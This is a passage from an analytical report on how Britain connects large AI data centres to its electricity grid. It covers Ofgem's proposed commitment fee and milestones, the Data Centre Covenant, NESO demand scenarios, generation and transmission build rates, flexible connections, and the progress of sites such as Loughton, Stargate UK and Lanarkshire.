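Ofgem also considered returning the fee in stages as a project advanced, or starting with a small fee that rose over time. Of the 120 organisations that responded to its earlier call for input, 76 supported some kind of fee. The rising fee had 36 supporters and the staged return 31, while only 18 supported the single lump sum that Ofgem chose. Ofgem scored the three designs out of five on each of four aims: deterring weak projects, encouraging them to leave, speeding up the rest, and simplicity. The lump sum scored 16, against 14 and 13 for the others, but all three designs tied at 11 on the aims other than simplicity.

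Data centres of 10 MW or more would have to meet a set of milestones. Soon after accepting an offer, a developer would have to show a non-binding agreement with a company that intends to use the computing capacity. Later it would need evidence that it had ordered transformers, switchgear or similar equipment. Before the final commitment to build, it would have to provide an independently certified design and either an investment-grade credit rating or enforceable financial backing. If it meant to lease or sell the site, it would also need a binding contract, which Ofgem would prefer to cover at least 20% of the computing capacity for at least a year. That is an easy test for a large project, since a site with 80% of its capacity uncontracted would pass. A developer that missed a milestone could lose its place in the queue.

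Customers may refuse to sign before the connection date is certain, but the developer needs a customer to keep the connection. Ofgem tries to avoid this deadlock by asking for a binding contract only at the last of these checks.

### Plan and Connect: choosing projects and building faster

Under Plan, ministers would choose some projects to go first. In March 2026 the UK government proposed that NESO and the network companies reserve future capacity for projects of national importance, and give them capacity freed when other projects leave the queue. At transmission level, these projects would also get priority when engineers design new connections in batches. AI Growth Zones are the main example for data centres, but the government also lists electric vehicle charging hubs and factories switching to electricity.

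If three speculative projects left the queue and freed 600 MW at a substation, the next suitable project in an ordinary queue would get the capacity. Under Plan, NESO could instead allocate it to an AI Growth Zone that applied much later.

The government has legal powers to do this quickly. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 allows ministers or the regulator to rewrite licences and industry codes, including the order in which projects connect. They can also direct companies to change connection agreements that developers have already signed. The normal process for major code changes can take several years.

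The Connections Accelerator Service, which began as a pilot in December 2025, brings together government departments, Ofgem, NESO and the network companies to look for ways to connect individual projects sooner. It does not guarantee an earlier date. Prisons and hospitals use it as well as data centres.

Connect covers the physical work. Ofgem wants to let developers build more of their own connection equipment, and the law firm Walker Morris (2026) notes that the plans include an independent transmission licence. The UK government has promised to work with Ofgem on ways for AI Growth Zone developers to build their own high-voltage infrastructure. Connect also covers flexible connections, which depend on conditions across the whole power system.

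This third part probably matters most for a gigawatt site. Removing weak projects can free existing or planned capacity, but Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* points out that available capacity depends on location and that removing those projects does not eliminate the construction work. A 50 MW site might use capacity given up by another project, but a 1.5 GW site would need several large departures in the same place, or new lines and substations.

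### The Data Centre Covenant

In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a Data Centre Covenant, which gives priority grid access to strategic data centres that meet certain conditions. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets a goal of 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Data centres in the queue have requested about twelve times that capacity, and eight projects of the average size in Ofgem's top band would meet the goal.

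HM Treasury encourages all data centres to meet the covenant's five tests and requires it of strategic ones. Developers must cover the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request. They must also agree a local investment plan linked to the size of the site. New facilities should use no more than 1.3 watts in total for each watt of computing, and operators of strategic sites should report their energy and water use every year. The other two tests concern national security and jobs, including a preference for British suppliers.

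In return, a "ministerial control centre" would speed up power and planning for the chosen sites, Alexander reports. The government would reserve grid connections for them, allocate extra power capacity, and allow on-site generation until they are connected. Koopman describes on-site generation as an exception for special circumstances. Before the Budget, Microsoft had pulled out of a planned AI data centre in Essex over delays in securing power.

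HM Treasury also writes that countries able to host and power data centres "will ensure their sovereignty". Hosting gives a government more options if computing capacity becomes scarce worldwide, but it does not determine who can switch a site off.

The covenant commits the government to priority access, but the rules for the rest of the queue were still unsettled in late autumn. Ofgem's consultation closed on 16 September 2026, with a decision due later in the year, and on 20 November Anthony at GridteamAI still described the fee as proposed. Green (2026) reports in *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog* that, a week after the consultation closed, Ofgem said it was minded to approve a financial commitment for battery projects. Ofgem also has to decide whether to change the guarantees that data centres already give for connection works, a change that an industry panel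 unanimously recommended in July.

In a sample of 19 data centres, Ofgem found that guarantees under the present method averaged 11.2%, apparently as a share of construction cost, and ranged from 0.9% to 46%. Under the new method they would average 0.2%. For the average project in the sample, the new guarantee and the commitment fee together would be less than the present guarantee. That weakens the complaint that the fee is unaffordable, and is in some tension with Ofgem's view that a place in the queue is cheap to hold.

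### Who should go first

Frontier Economics agrees that speculation is a problem but objects to the timing of the fee. Hyperscalers typically secure space 24 to 36 months before they need it, while a grid connection can take seven years. The developer of a 500 MW site would have to guarantee £120 million to £360 million years before any customer was ready to sign. Frontier thinks the fee would therefore test the size of a company's balance sheet more than the quality of its project. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the fee could fall due before the developer has secured all its land and planning rights.

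Ofgem replies that if nobody will back a project financially, the market probably doubts that it will be built. It also tested the fee on a hypothetical 100 MW site that would earn 14.7% a year without the fee. The highest fee would lower that return to 14.2% if the site connected in 2029 and to 13.0% if it connected in 2035, still above the 10.95% average cost of capital that developers reported. Ofgem concludes that the fee would not materially affect viable projects, which might gain from a shorter queue.

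The same model is less reassuring in money terms, because the highest fee cuts the present value of the 2035 site by about a third, from £127 million to £84 million. The model also assumes that the developer finishes the site and gets the fee back, so it includes the cost of tying up the money but not the risk of losing it. That risk is Frontier Economics' main concern, and it is greatest for the projects with the longest waits.

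A flat rate would also take up a larger share of construction costs at the biggest sites. Projects of 500 MW or more reported an average cost of £7.5 million per MW, so the fee would be between 3.2% and 9.6% of that. Ofgem noticed the lower costs but had figures for only 19 such projects and preferred a simple rule. Hyperscalers could most easily afford the fee. If smaller developers dropped out, American companies would probably own more of Britain's large sites, making it easier for Britain to host compute but harder to control it.

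Frontier Economics suggests asking for outline planning permission and a smaller guarantee at the start, then raising the guarantee as the connection date approaches. Ofgem decided against a planning test because local authorities differ and permission could lapse before a distant connection date. Frontier Economics responds that developers could renew the permission as the project matures. A rising guarantee fits the way customers commit, and it had the most support among respondents, but it would let speculative projects stay in the queue cheaply for longer.

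Other critics object to giving data centres priority at all. Reserving capacity for an AI Growth Zone can leave less for factories, charging hubs and new homes on the same part of the network. Denmark, by contrast, is moving data centres to the back of its queue. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and would undermine Britain's climate commitments.

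The government replies that the priority list also covers other kinds of project, and that new demand could spread the energy system's fixed costs over more users. The second claim depends on data centres paying for the grid reinforcement they cause. The trade body Energy UK (2026) cites projections that data centres could use 12% of Great Britain's electricity by 2050, so dividing the costs wrongly would affect every household's bill.

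Building data centres in northern Scotland could ease the conflict, because they could use wind power that the lines south cannot carry. NESO's head, Fintan Slye, told developers in May 2026 that NESO would help them if they went to Scotland. But CMS noted that data centres face no regional cap like the one on generators, and the government has said only that it is considering a more planned process for them in a later phase of reform.

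## System plans: building power stations and lines in time

A developer at the front of the connection queue still depends on other companies to build lines and power stations. NESO's Future Energy Scenarios, updated every year, project what Great Britain will need. The 2025 edition has three pathways to net-zero emissions by 2050, a slower case called Falling Behind, and a ten-year forecast. The pathways differ in how far users shift their demand to suit the system, and in how much the country relies on hydrogen instead of electricity to replace fossil fuels. According to NESO's *Taking an economic lens to our Future Energy Scenarios*, none of the pathways is a prediction.

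### What the scenarios assume about data centres

In written evidence to MPs, NESO gave a central forecast of 5.2 GW of data centre capacity connected in 2030, with a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. Those data centres would use just over 20 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) a year. BeBeez reported that the 2.4 GW connected when NESO prepared the scenarios used about 7.6 TWh, and that consumption in 2050 could be between 30 and 71 TWh.

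Data centres with 5.2 GW of connected capacity would use about 46 TWh a year if they ran without a break. NESO expects them to use about 20 TWh, which means drawing about 44% of their capacity on average, compared with about 36% for existing data centres. That is reasonable for ordinary data centres, which often have spare capacity and quiet hours, but training sites run their chips around the clock. If the whole 5.2 GW were AI sites drawing 90% of their capacity, they would use 41 TWh, twice what NESO expects.

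NESO also expects data centres' demand to grow slowly at first. Companies told it that a data centre takes seven years on average to reach its full draw after connection. If its demand grew steadily, a 1.2 GW site would draw only about 170 MW at the end of its first year. The average British data centre in 2025 was 12 MW, a hundredth of that size. NESO's range mostly reflects many ordinary data centres filling up gradually. A single site the size of Microsoft's Fairwater in 2028, about 2.7 GW, would equal the gap between the top and bottom of the range.

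NESO expected its summer 2026 update to show more connected capacity, possibly with lower energy use. The engineering consultancy Buro Happold forecast that AI alone would use more than 100 TWh a year in the UK by 2030, according to New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026). That would take over 11 GW running constantly, nearly twice the top of NESO's range for all data centres. Given the long waits for connections, NESO's range is much more plausible.

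### A one-gigawatt site, worked through

If cooling and losses add 20%, a British site with 1 GW of IT power would draw 1.2 GW continuously, or about 10.5 TWh a year. Great Britain uses 290 TWh a year, according to NESO's *Bold and sustained action on clean energy “imperative” now and beyond 2030* (2025), so the site would use the equivalent of 3.6% of that. Its consumption would also equal more than four-fifths of the growth in data centre consumption that NESO forecasts by 2030.

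The wind capacity needed to match that energy depends on the load factor, a wind farm's average output as a percentage of its maximum. The table uses load factors of 40% offshore and 27% onshore, which are reasonable round figures for Britain. For the calm week, it uses 10% offshore.

| | 1 GW of IT power | 4 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous draw | 1.2 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Energy per year | 10.5 TWh | 42 TWh |
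| Share of present British consumption | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Offshore wind that matches it over a year | 3 GW | 12 GW |
| Or onshore wind | 4.4 GW | 17.8 GW |
| Shortfall in a calm week, with the offshore wind built | 0.9 GW, or 150 GWh | 3.6 GW, or 605 GWh |

A 4 GW site would be a serious national commitment. British electricity demand should reach 370 to 408 TWh a year by 2035, according to Energy Central's *UK Electricity Grid Operator Boosts Forecast for Demand Growth*. The site's 42 TWh would equal between a third and a half of the expected growth in demand. NESO expects most of that growth to come from electric vehicles, industry and a growing population.

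Wind farms that generate as much electricity in a year as a site uses cannot keep it running through a calm week. The smaller site would lack 150 GWh in such a week, more than batteries could supply. The government's plan for 2030 includes 23 to 27 GW of batteries. If each could discharge for two hours at full power, 27 GW would hold 54 GWh, about a third of the shortfall. Cables to neighbouring countries help when those countries have power to spare, but a calm spell often covers much of north-west Europe. Most of the 150 GWh would have to come from gas or nuclear stations.

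Britain needs enough of these stations to meet demand at the worst moment. NESO tests this before each winter by modelling about 30,000 combinations of demand, weather and power station availability, the Rural Services Network (2026) reports. It reduces the capacity it counts for each type of plant to allow for the chance that the plant will be unavailable, then compares the total with demand at the peak of an average cold spell. The forecast surplus for the winter of 2026/27 is 5.9 GW, according to EconoTimes' *Great Britain Forecasts Enough Winter Energy Supply Despite Tight Days* (2026). The 1 GW site would use a fifth of that surplus and the 4 GW site about four-fifths.

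NESO's earlier estimate of a 5.5 GW surplus was 8.8% of peak demand, which implies a peak of about 62 GW, far above the 45 GW that Ofgem gives for 2025. NESO probably includes its own reserve and the demand that small local generators meet. No large site could open this winter in any case, and the surplus will change as power stations open and close. Electrical Review's *Storage growth helps offset demand rise in NESO winter margin forecast* says new batteries, gas plants and wind farms are supporting the surplus this year.

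Britain has more spare generating capacity outside peak hours. Gas plants are partly idle on most nights, even in winter, and could supply a large site by burning more fuel. This would raise emissions and gas imports, but the site would not need a new power station as long as it drew less power on the few evenings when supply is tightest.

### Power stations: required and achieved rates

The government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan, published in December 2024, aims for clean sources to produce as much electricity as Great Britain uses in a typical year, and at least 95% of the electricity it generates. The plan sets a capacity range for each technology. EconoTimes' *UK Budget Links Clean-Power Projects to Bill, Grid and System Tests* (2026) still gave the offshore wind target as 43 to 50 GW in October 2026. The table compares the rates the plan requires over six years with rough averages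 for the previous decade.

| Technology | In place, December 2024 | Range for 2030 | Needed per year | Added per year, 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind | 14.8 GW | 43–50 GW | 4.7–5.9 GW | about 1 GW |
| Onshore wind | 14.2 GW | 27–29 GW | 2.1–2.5 GW | about 0.6 GW |
| Solar | 16.6 GW | 45–47 GW | 4.7–5.1 GW | about 1.1 GW |

Companies would have to install offshore wind at about five times the previous rate, and onshore wind and solar at about four times. At the old rate, the 3 GW of offshore wind that matches a 1 GW site would take three years to install, and the 12 GW for a 4 GW site would take twelve. At the new rate, they would take about eight months and two and a half years. The plan's ranges already allow for the rise in demand that NESO forecast, so a frontier site outside that forecast would need extra wind farms or rely more on gas.

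New nuclear stations will come too late for this decade. In 2016 the French state company EDF approved Hinkley Point C, a 3.2 GW station in Somerset, and expected its first reactor to start in 2025. By January 2024 EDF expected it to start between 2029 and 2031. Sizewell C, a station of the same design in Suffolk, will open in 2039 at the earliest, according to the National Audit Office. Even at full output it would supply only two-thirds of the 4 GW site. The government has chosen Wylfa in Wales for the first British small modular reactors, which manufacturers would make largely in factories. The first three would produce about 1.4 GW, enough for the 1 GW site, but the government does not expect power from them until the mid-2030s.

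Gas plants are quicker to build, but their turbines are scarce. By 2025, a new buyer of a large turbine typically faced delivery around 2029 or later because the main manufacturers had long order books. The Clean Power plan keeps about 35 GW of gas capacity, roughly what Britain already has, as a reserve for windless periods. A site that opens in the early 2030s would most likely get its firm power from those existing plants.

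### The generation queue and its dates

Wind and solar farms also need grid connections. In December 2025 NESO cut the queue of power stations and storage from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, of which 132 GW should connect by 2030 and the other 151 GW by 2035 (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026, *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*). NESO's data list 555 GW of projects without a fixed date. Developers of about 60% of that capacity had asked for an offer without a date or had not applied for a firm offer. Another 39% was ready to build but exceeded the government's limits for its technology. Less than 1% failed the readiness test.

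Batteries still take up much of the shorter queue. NESO gave places to 83 GW of them, about three times what the 2030 plan requires, mostly because the rules protected projects that already had planning permission or a government-backed contract.

The firm offers are late as well. NESO planned to send them all by the end of September 2026, but developers with projects due by 2035 may now wait until the end of January 2027, and some on the local networks until the end of March. NESO had to reissue 51% of the first offers to protected projects. In February Ofgem reported that 210 of 340 protected projects would get a different connection date or point. These were the projects furthest along, so dates further down the queue are probably even less reliable.

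### Lines that arrive after the power stations

Most of Britain's transmission network dates from the 1950s to the 1970s, when large coal stations stood fairly near the cities, whereas wind farms are mostly in Scotland and off the east coast. The Public Accounts Committee's *Clean Power by 2030* estimates that Britain needs about twice as much new transmission infrastructure by 2030 as it built in the past decade. To do that in roughly half the time, the network companies would have to build about four times as fast.

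The National Audit Office's *Upgrading the electricity transmission network* says that delivering all the upgrades by 2030 "will be very challenging", and the companies already expect to finish some of them later. Anthony at GridteamAI, citing the same audit, reports that as of March 2026 the companies forecast that 50 of the 56 upgrades essential to the 2030 plan would finish after their optimal dates. The auditors also expect some new power stations to connect before the lines meant to carry their output are finished.

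Eastern Green Link 1, a subsea cable from Torness in Scotland to Hawthorn Pit in County Durham, shows how long a major line can take. *Grid lock* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) traces its history. Planners proposed the cable in 2009, and its owners received full construction funding in 2024. The grid required it in 2027, but by April 2025 Ofgem expected it in April 2029, twenty years after the proposal. For a training site that needs a new long-distance line, the useful comparison is the delay after funding and planning were well advanced.

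Three other lines on Ofgem's fast track have slipped further. NESO needed Eastern Green Links 3 and 4, and a line from Grimsby to Walpole, in 2030. After the owners redesigned the projects and asked for a deadline at the end of 2034, Ofgem set targets of December 2033 for Grimsby to Walpole and August 2034 for the two cables.

Official targets can make this record look better than it is. On the fast track, Ofgem sets each target 12 months after the date the grid needs the line, and charges penalties only for delays beyond the target. A company can therefore earn a reward for early delivery even if it finishes the line almost a year after the grid needs it. A data centre developer should plan around the date the line is needed and the owner's latest forecast, and treat the regulatory target with caution.

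The delays also cost money. Constraint costs, which NESO pays to turn wind farms down and gas plants up when lines are full, rose from £1.37 billion in 2024–25 to about £2 billion the following year, and NESO forecasts £3.9 billion for 2027. Without upgrades, they could reach £12.7 billion in 2030, according to the Public Accounts Committee. NESO's estimate of the cost of transmission for the 2030s has also risen, reaching £89 billion in June 2026, 53% more than in its 2024 plan, Enerdata reports.

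### Moving the demand to the wind

A data centre in Scotland could use the surplus wind power there, but about 1.7 GW of Britain's 2.4 GW of data centre capacity is within 20 miles of London, according to Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*. New sites in the capital face waits of 7 to 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 years in competing European cities, according to Buro Happold.

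Data centres clustered around London because banks and telecoms companies need fast responses. Data centres that run language models can be farther from their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 km from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about 10 seconds to write 1,000 words. A signal from Aberdeen to London takes about 3 milliseconds. Training has no users waiting for a response, so developers have even more freedom to put training sites where power is available.

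Electricity prices have given developers little reason to choose one part of Britain over another. Britain has a single wholesale price, and in July 2025 the government decided to keep it instead of letting prices vary by zone. AI Growth Zones will be a partial exception from April 2027, when data centres in eligible zones will get a discount of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the north-east of England, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). The government wants the discount to match the constraint costs that the data centre saves, so that other customers pay nothing extra.

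The department estimates that a 500 MW site could save up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, this implies that the site uses about 3.3 TWh a year, or 76% of what it would use at full power all year. A site drawing 1.2 GW all year would save about £250 million at the same rate, but its discount per unit should be lower, because the quoted rates are for a 500 MW site and a larger site's demand would exceed the surplus wind more often.

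The surplus the site could use depends on how often the lines are full. If they were full for a third of the year, the site could take at most 3.5 TWh of wind power that NESO would otherwise switch off, and would need at least 7 TWh from the rest of the system. On calm days that power might have to come north from England. Scotland's last nuclear station, Torness, is due to close in 2030, so security of supply on those days will matter more.

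The case for the discount also weakens as the grid improves, because new cables between Scotland and England would reduce constraint costs and therefore the savings that the discount rewards. The government will review the discount in 2030, before many sites now seeking connections could open, so a developer planning to run a site for fifteen years or more cannot count on it for most of that time. If the cables are delayed further, the case for building in Scotland will last longer, at the expense of other electricity customers.

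NESO expects at most 20% of future data centre demand to go to Scotland, even with strong incentives, partly because sites also need water and telecoms links. A fifth of its 2030 forecast is about 1 GW, less than the facility power of the 1 GW site in the example. But NESO's estimate covers all data centres, many of which have reasons to be near London. A government could physically put one large training site in Scotland if it found a strong enough connection point and a reliable supply for days with little wind.

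### Flexible connections

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) explains why flexible, or non-firm, connections can free so much capacity. Network companies usually compare a new user's maximum draw with the room left at the yearly peak and refuse the connection if it does not fit, even though the network has room to spare most of the time. Building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months, while grid works take 5 to 10 years, so a site that can avoid the peaks could start years earlier.

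Song and colleagues cite an estimate by Duke University researchers that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new load, about 10% of the country's peak demand, if the new users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could have used in a year. That equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, which the researchers spread over about 85 hours of mostly partial cuts.

The same proportion probably would not hold in Britain. Many American grids have short peaks on hot summer afternoons, while Britain is most at risk on cold, still winter evenings, which can come several days in a row. If the proportion did hold, 10% of a 45 GW peak would be 4.5 GW, close to the 4.8 GW that the larger example site draws. The Duke researchers also left out the limits of individual lines, so a site could agree to avoid the national peak and still have no connection because the local substation is full.

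Operators have shown they can make such cuts. In a National Grid trial, a data centre cut its demand by a third within seconds without disrupting critical calculations, according to Electric Insights. Google moved non-urgent work to other places and times of day in Europe during the high prices of winter 2022–23. If the 1 GW site could cut by a third, its draw on a tight evening would fall from 1.2 GW to 0.8 GW, and the system would still need firm power for the rest. Cutting the whole 1.2 GW would remove the need for new firm capacity, at least for the peak.

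Planned shutdowns mainly delay a training run, because developers save the state of the model at regular intervals and so lose little finished work. Shutting down for 1% of the year takes 88 hours. If all of those hours fell within a 100-day run in winter, the run would finish about four days late. At 5%, the top of the range that Epoch AI describes, the same run could finish 18 days late. Shutting down completely for one calm week each year would take the site offline for 1.9% of the year and delay any run in progress by a week.

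Idle chips are also expensive. Epoch AI puts the construction and equipment cost of OpenAI's Abilene site at $32 billion. Written off evenly over five years, that means 1% downtime would waste about $64 million a year. Opening the site several years earlier in return would easily make up for the loss. Partial cuts may cost less, since chips usually do more work per watt at lower power. Sites could also delay experiments and other separable jobs first, leaving the main training run alone.

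Very fast cuts by thousands of chips could disturb the grid, so operators would want to reduce the load gradually and with notice. The contract also has to limit how often the network company can call for cuts, because a lender cannot price an unlimited risk. A limit on hours per year would suit a training run better than a limit on the number of cuts, since each stop adds some time for restarting.

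Developers seem willing to consider the terms. When NESO asked projects seeking connections, 81% said they would accept a phased, gradually increasing or non-firm connection in exchange for an earlier date. But survey answers aren't binding, and NESO also told MPs that providing flexibility is not a priority for every data centre. Developers' responses to an actual contract with a stated number of hours would be better evidence.

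### Checking the 30 GW comparison

According to Epoch AI, the 30 GW that American AI data centres may need by late 2027 is about 90% of the average power generated in Britain in 2024, 50% of that in France and 25% of that in Japan. Epoch describes these as shares of "generation capacity", which normally means the most that a country's power stations could produce together, but according to a note in its article, it used the electricity each country actually generated.

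The arithmetic confirms the note. If 30 GW is 90% of the British figure, the full figure is 33 GW, or 292 TWh over a year, almost the same as the 290 TWh that NESO gives for demand. The French figure works out at 60 GW, or about 526 TWh a year, and the Japanese at 120 GW, or about 1,050 TWh. All three are close to what those countries generated in 2024 and far below their installed capacity. Great Britain had about 91 GW of power stations in late 2024, according to the table in the Clean Power plan, while France has roughly 150 GW and Japan more than 300 GW.

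| Country | 30 GW as a share of average output | 30 GW as a share of installed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 90% | about a third |
| France | about 50% | about a fifth |
| Japan | about 25% | a tenth or less |

Data centres run constantly, so average output is a fairer comparison for their energy use than installed capacity, which makes the task look too easy because wind and solar farms rarely produce their maximum. Neither figure measures the ability to meet demand on a winter evening. NESO's June estimate of the winter surplus implies about 68 GW of dependable British capacity. A 30 GW load would take 44% of that, and the surplus is under 6 GW.

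The 90% figure is therefore right as a share of average output, but it applies to the whole American fleet. Epoch notes that middle-sized countries could still host a few gigawatt-scale data centres, and the shares in the worked example are more relevant to a single site of that size.

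## Project histories: Britain's announced AI sites

Individual projects show where building stops more clearly than queue records and energy scenarios, which cover hundreds of proposals at once. Britain starts from a low base, with only one operating data centre above 100 MW of IT power, a campus near Cardiff run by the American company Vantage. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, puts sites above 100 MW at 7% of a national total of about 2.1 GW, so the Cardiff campus is roughly 150 MW, a seventh the size of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

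The table lists the main sites that companies and ministers have announced since 2025.

| Site | Planned size | Promised date | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, Essex | 50 MW, later 90 MW | early 2027 | grid power in the 2030s; main customer gone |
| Stargate UK, north-east England | 8,000 chips, later up to 31,000 | first quarter of 2026 | paused in April 2026 |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | 500 MW or more | in stages | first £300 million raised; building under way |
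| Cambois, near Blyth | up to ten buildings | first phase to start in 2027 | preparatory works due from late 2025 |
| Elsham Wolds, North Lincolnshire | 1 GW | start in 2027, ten years to build | planning permission granted |
| East Havering, London | 600 MW | start in June 2026 | no planning application |

### Loughton

In September 2025, during President Trump's visit to Britain, Microsoft and Nscale announced what Microsoft called the country's largest supercomputer. Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI data centres, pledged £2 billion for the site. Microsoft agreed to rent the computing capacity for its Azure cloud service. Nscale planned to deliver 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips in the first quarter of 2027.

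Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the order of 23,040 would fill 320 racks. At about 140 kW a rack, they would draw about 45 MW, which fits the 50 MW announced for the first stage. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) links the chips to the later 90 MW stage, but that is about twice the power they would need. With cooling and losses, the first stage would need 60 to 70 MW from the grid.

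New Carlisle has about twenty times as much IT power as Loughton. If one GB300 is equivalent to two and a half H100s, Loughton would have had about 58,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the largest site in the world had in August 2024. Loughton, Britain's flagship, would have been useful for research, inference and training mid-sized models, but not for training frontier models.

The grid connection was due by the end of 2026, but grid officials then told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s. On 18 October 2026, the *Telegraph* reported that Microsoft had pulled out.

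Reports differ on why Microsoft withdrew. Patrizio writes that the delay made the schedule unworkable for the company. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters identified no reason. Microsoft at first declined to comment, then confirmed the withdrawal, saying only that the decision "relates to a single site". The link to power is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Chips delivered in early 2027 would have had no grid electricity for three years, and at recent rates of improvement the leading chips of 2030 would do more than twice as much computing per watt.

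Microsoft could also have lost confidence in Nscale, but this was probably not its main reason for pulling out of Loughton, because it has not cut back elsewhere. Nscale lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*), and its site at Glomfjord in Norway was running six months late. But Microsoft has kept agreements with Nscale worth $44 billion until 2033, and the two are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

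Loughton also shows that a small site may not get a quick connection. UK Power Networks, which runs the local distribution lines, told the *Guardian* that many data centres cannot operate until work on the wider transmission network is finished. A 70 MW site can wait as long as a much larger one if both depend on the same overloaded equipment.

BEC Business Cluster's *Data Centre Uptake to Accelerate in the UK*, written while Microsoft was still the main customer, describes talks between Nscale and Bloom Energy about running the Loughton site on fuel cells until it had a grid connection. Bloom's fuel cells usually run on natural gas. Nscale still intends to build at Loughton and is considering on-site generation while it seeks an earlier connection, but it now has to find another customer.

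### Stargate UK

Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in the same month as Loughton. OpenAI committed only to "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, 8,000 chips would need about 17 MW and 31,000 would need about 67 MW.

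The companies mentioned several sites but named only Cobalt Park on Tyneside, which has about 35 MW of data centre capacity. OpenAI might have taken the first chips in the first quarter of 2026, but it paused the project on 9 April. By then, nobody had applied for planning permission to expand Cobalt Park or begun construction there.

OpenAI said it was still exploring Stargate UK and would go ahead once regulation and energy costs made a long-term investment workable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) put the pause in the context of OpenAI reining in its spending before a share listing.

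The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The government had leaned towards letting AI developers train on copyrighted works without permission. After a campaign by musicians and other artists, it backed down in late March and adopted an interim position that barred open access. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright issues. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, accepted that both complaints were real but thought the pause was calculated, perhaps to win clearer government support.

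Copyright rules on training are an odd reason to pause this project. Its stated purpose was to deploy OpenAI's technology in Britain, which mostly means running finished models for British users. A developer can train a model abroad and run it in Britain, as OpenAI already does for customers such as NatWest. Energy costs are a more plausible reason, because a site that runs models has electricity bills throughout its life. The listing is also a plausible reason, and OpenAI had signed nothing that made leaving expensive. Britain lost some local capacity to run models, but the pause had little effect on frontier training.

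### The growth zones and other large sites

The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas it considers capable of supporting data centres of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). In January 2025 it named the first, Culham in Oxfordshire, the site of Britain's main fusion research laboratory. The plan was to begin with 100 MW and grow to 500 MW. *What's driving the surge in data centre construction projects in the UK?* (Pounds, updated December 2026) lists Dumfries and Galloway, Norfolk, Northumberland, Lincolnshire and Fife as the places with the country's biggest data centre schemes. Culham is not on the list, but this is weak evidence of slow progress, since a first stage of 100 MW might be too small to be included.

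Lanarkshire has made more progress. The government announced the zone in January 2026 with £8.2 billion of private investment and £5 million of public money, Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'* (2026) reports. In August the developer, DataVita, raised £300 million from five lenders to expand one data centre and build a second. The National Wealth Fund, a state investment body, guaranteed £202 million of it. DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said in the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) that work was well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted".

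That is the best news from any of these sites, but the sum is under 4% of the £8.2 billion. At Ofgem's average construction cost of £9.5 million per MW, it would pay for about 30 MW. Lenders needed a public guarantee for two-thirds of this first stage. The only tenant announced for the zone's main data centre is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. Alexander considers the company very vulnerable if investors lose confidence in the AI boom.

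The zone's power supply is also in dispute. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a *Guardian* investigation in July alleged the developers had misrepresented their plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to the site. That month the Scottish National Party, which governs Scotland, voted for a freeze on all new data centres. Stan (2026), in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*, thought the freeze could stall the zone. Six weeks later the Scottish government's economy secretary welcomed the £300 million, so the vote had not stopped the first stage. The vote could matter more to the later stages, which would make the site large.

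At Cambois, in the north-eastern growth zone, the investment firm Blackstone is funding a £10 billion campus of up to ten data centres. Britishvolt planned a flagship battery factory on the same land but collapsed in January 2023. Blackstone has far more money, and the first data centre phase is due to start in 2027, according to Pounds. Even at American speed, a site that breaks ground in 2027 would not reach a gigawatt before 2028, when Microsoft's Fairwater should have more than two gigawatts.

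Elsham Wolds, a former air base in North Lincolnshire, is the only British project in the table with a stated size close to today's frontier. Its developer won planning permission in 2026, and Data Centre Review's *The UK’s data centre pipeline continues to soar* (2026) called the site one of the country's largest AI campuses. Work should start in 2027 and take ten years, so Elsham would reach the size of the largest American site of 2026 in about 2037. Per MW, its £7.5 billion budget matches the £7.5 million average that Ofgem found for very large projects.

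East Havering's budget is less convincing. The developer, Digital Reef, quotes £1.7 billion for 600 MW, or £2.8 million per MW, which is low enough that the figure may cover only part of the scheme. The site is on protected green belt land, and the local council and environmental groups oppose the project. The promised start date has passed without a planning application.

### How much of the pipeline is under way

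These sites seem fairly typical. Science Works research published in October 2026 found that 13% of planned capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. The percentage under construction depends heavily on which proposals count as planned. CITP, a British trade policy research centre, used a commercial database and found 0.87 GW under construction at the end of 2025 and another 10.88 GW announced or permitted, which puts the share under construction at only 7%.

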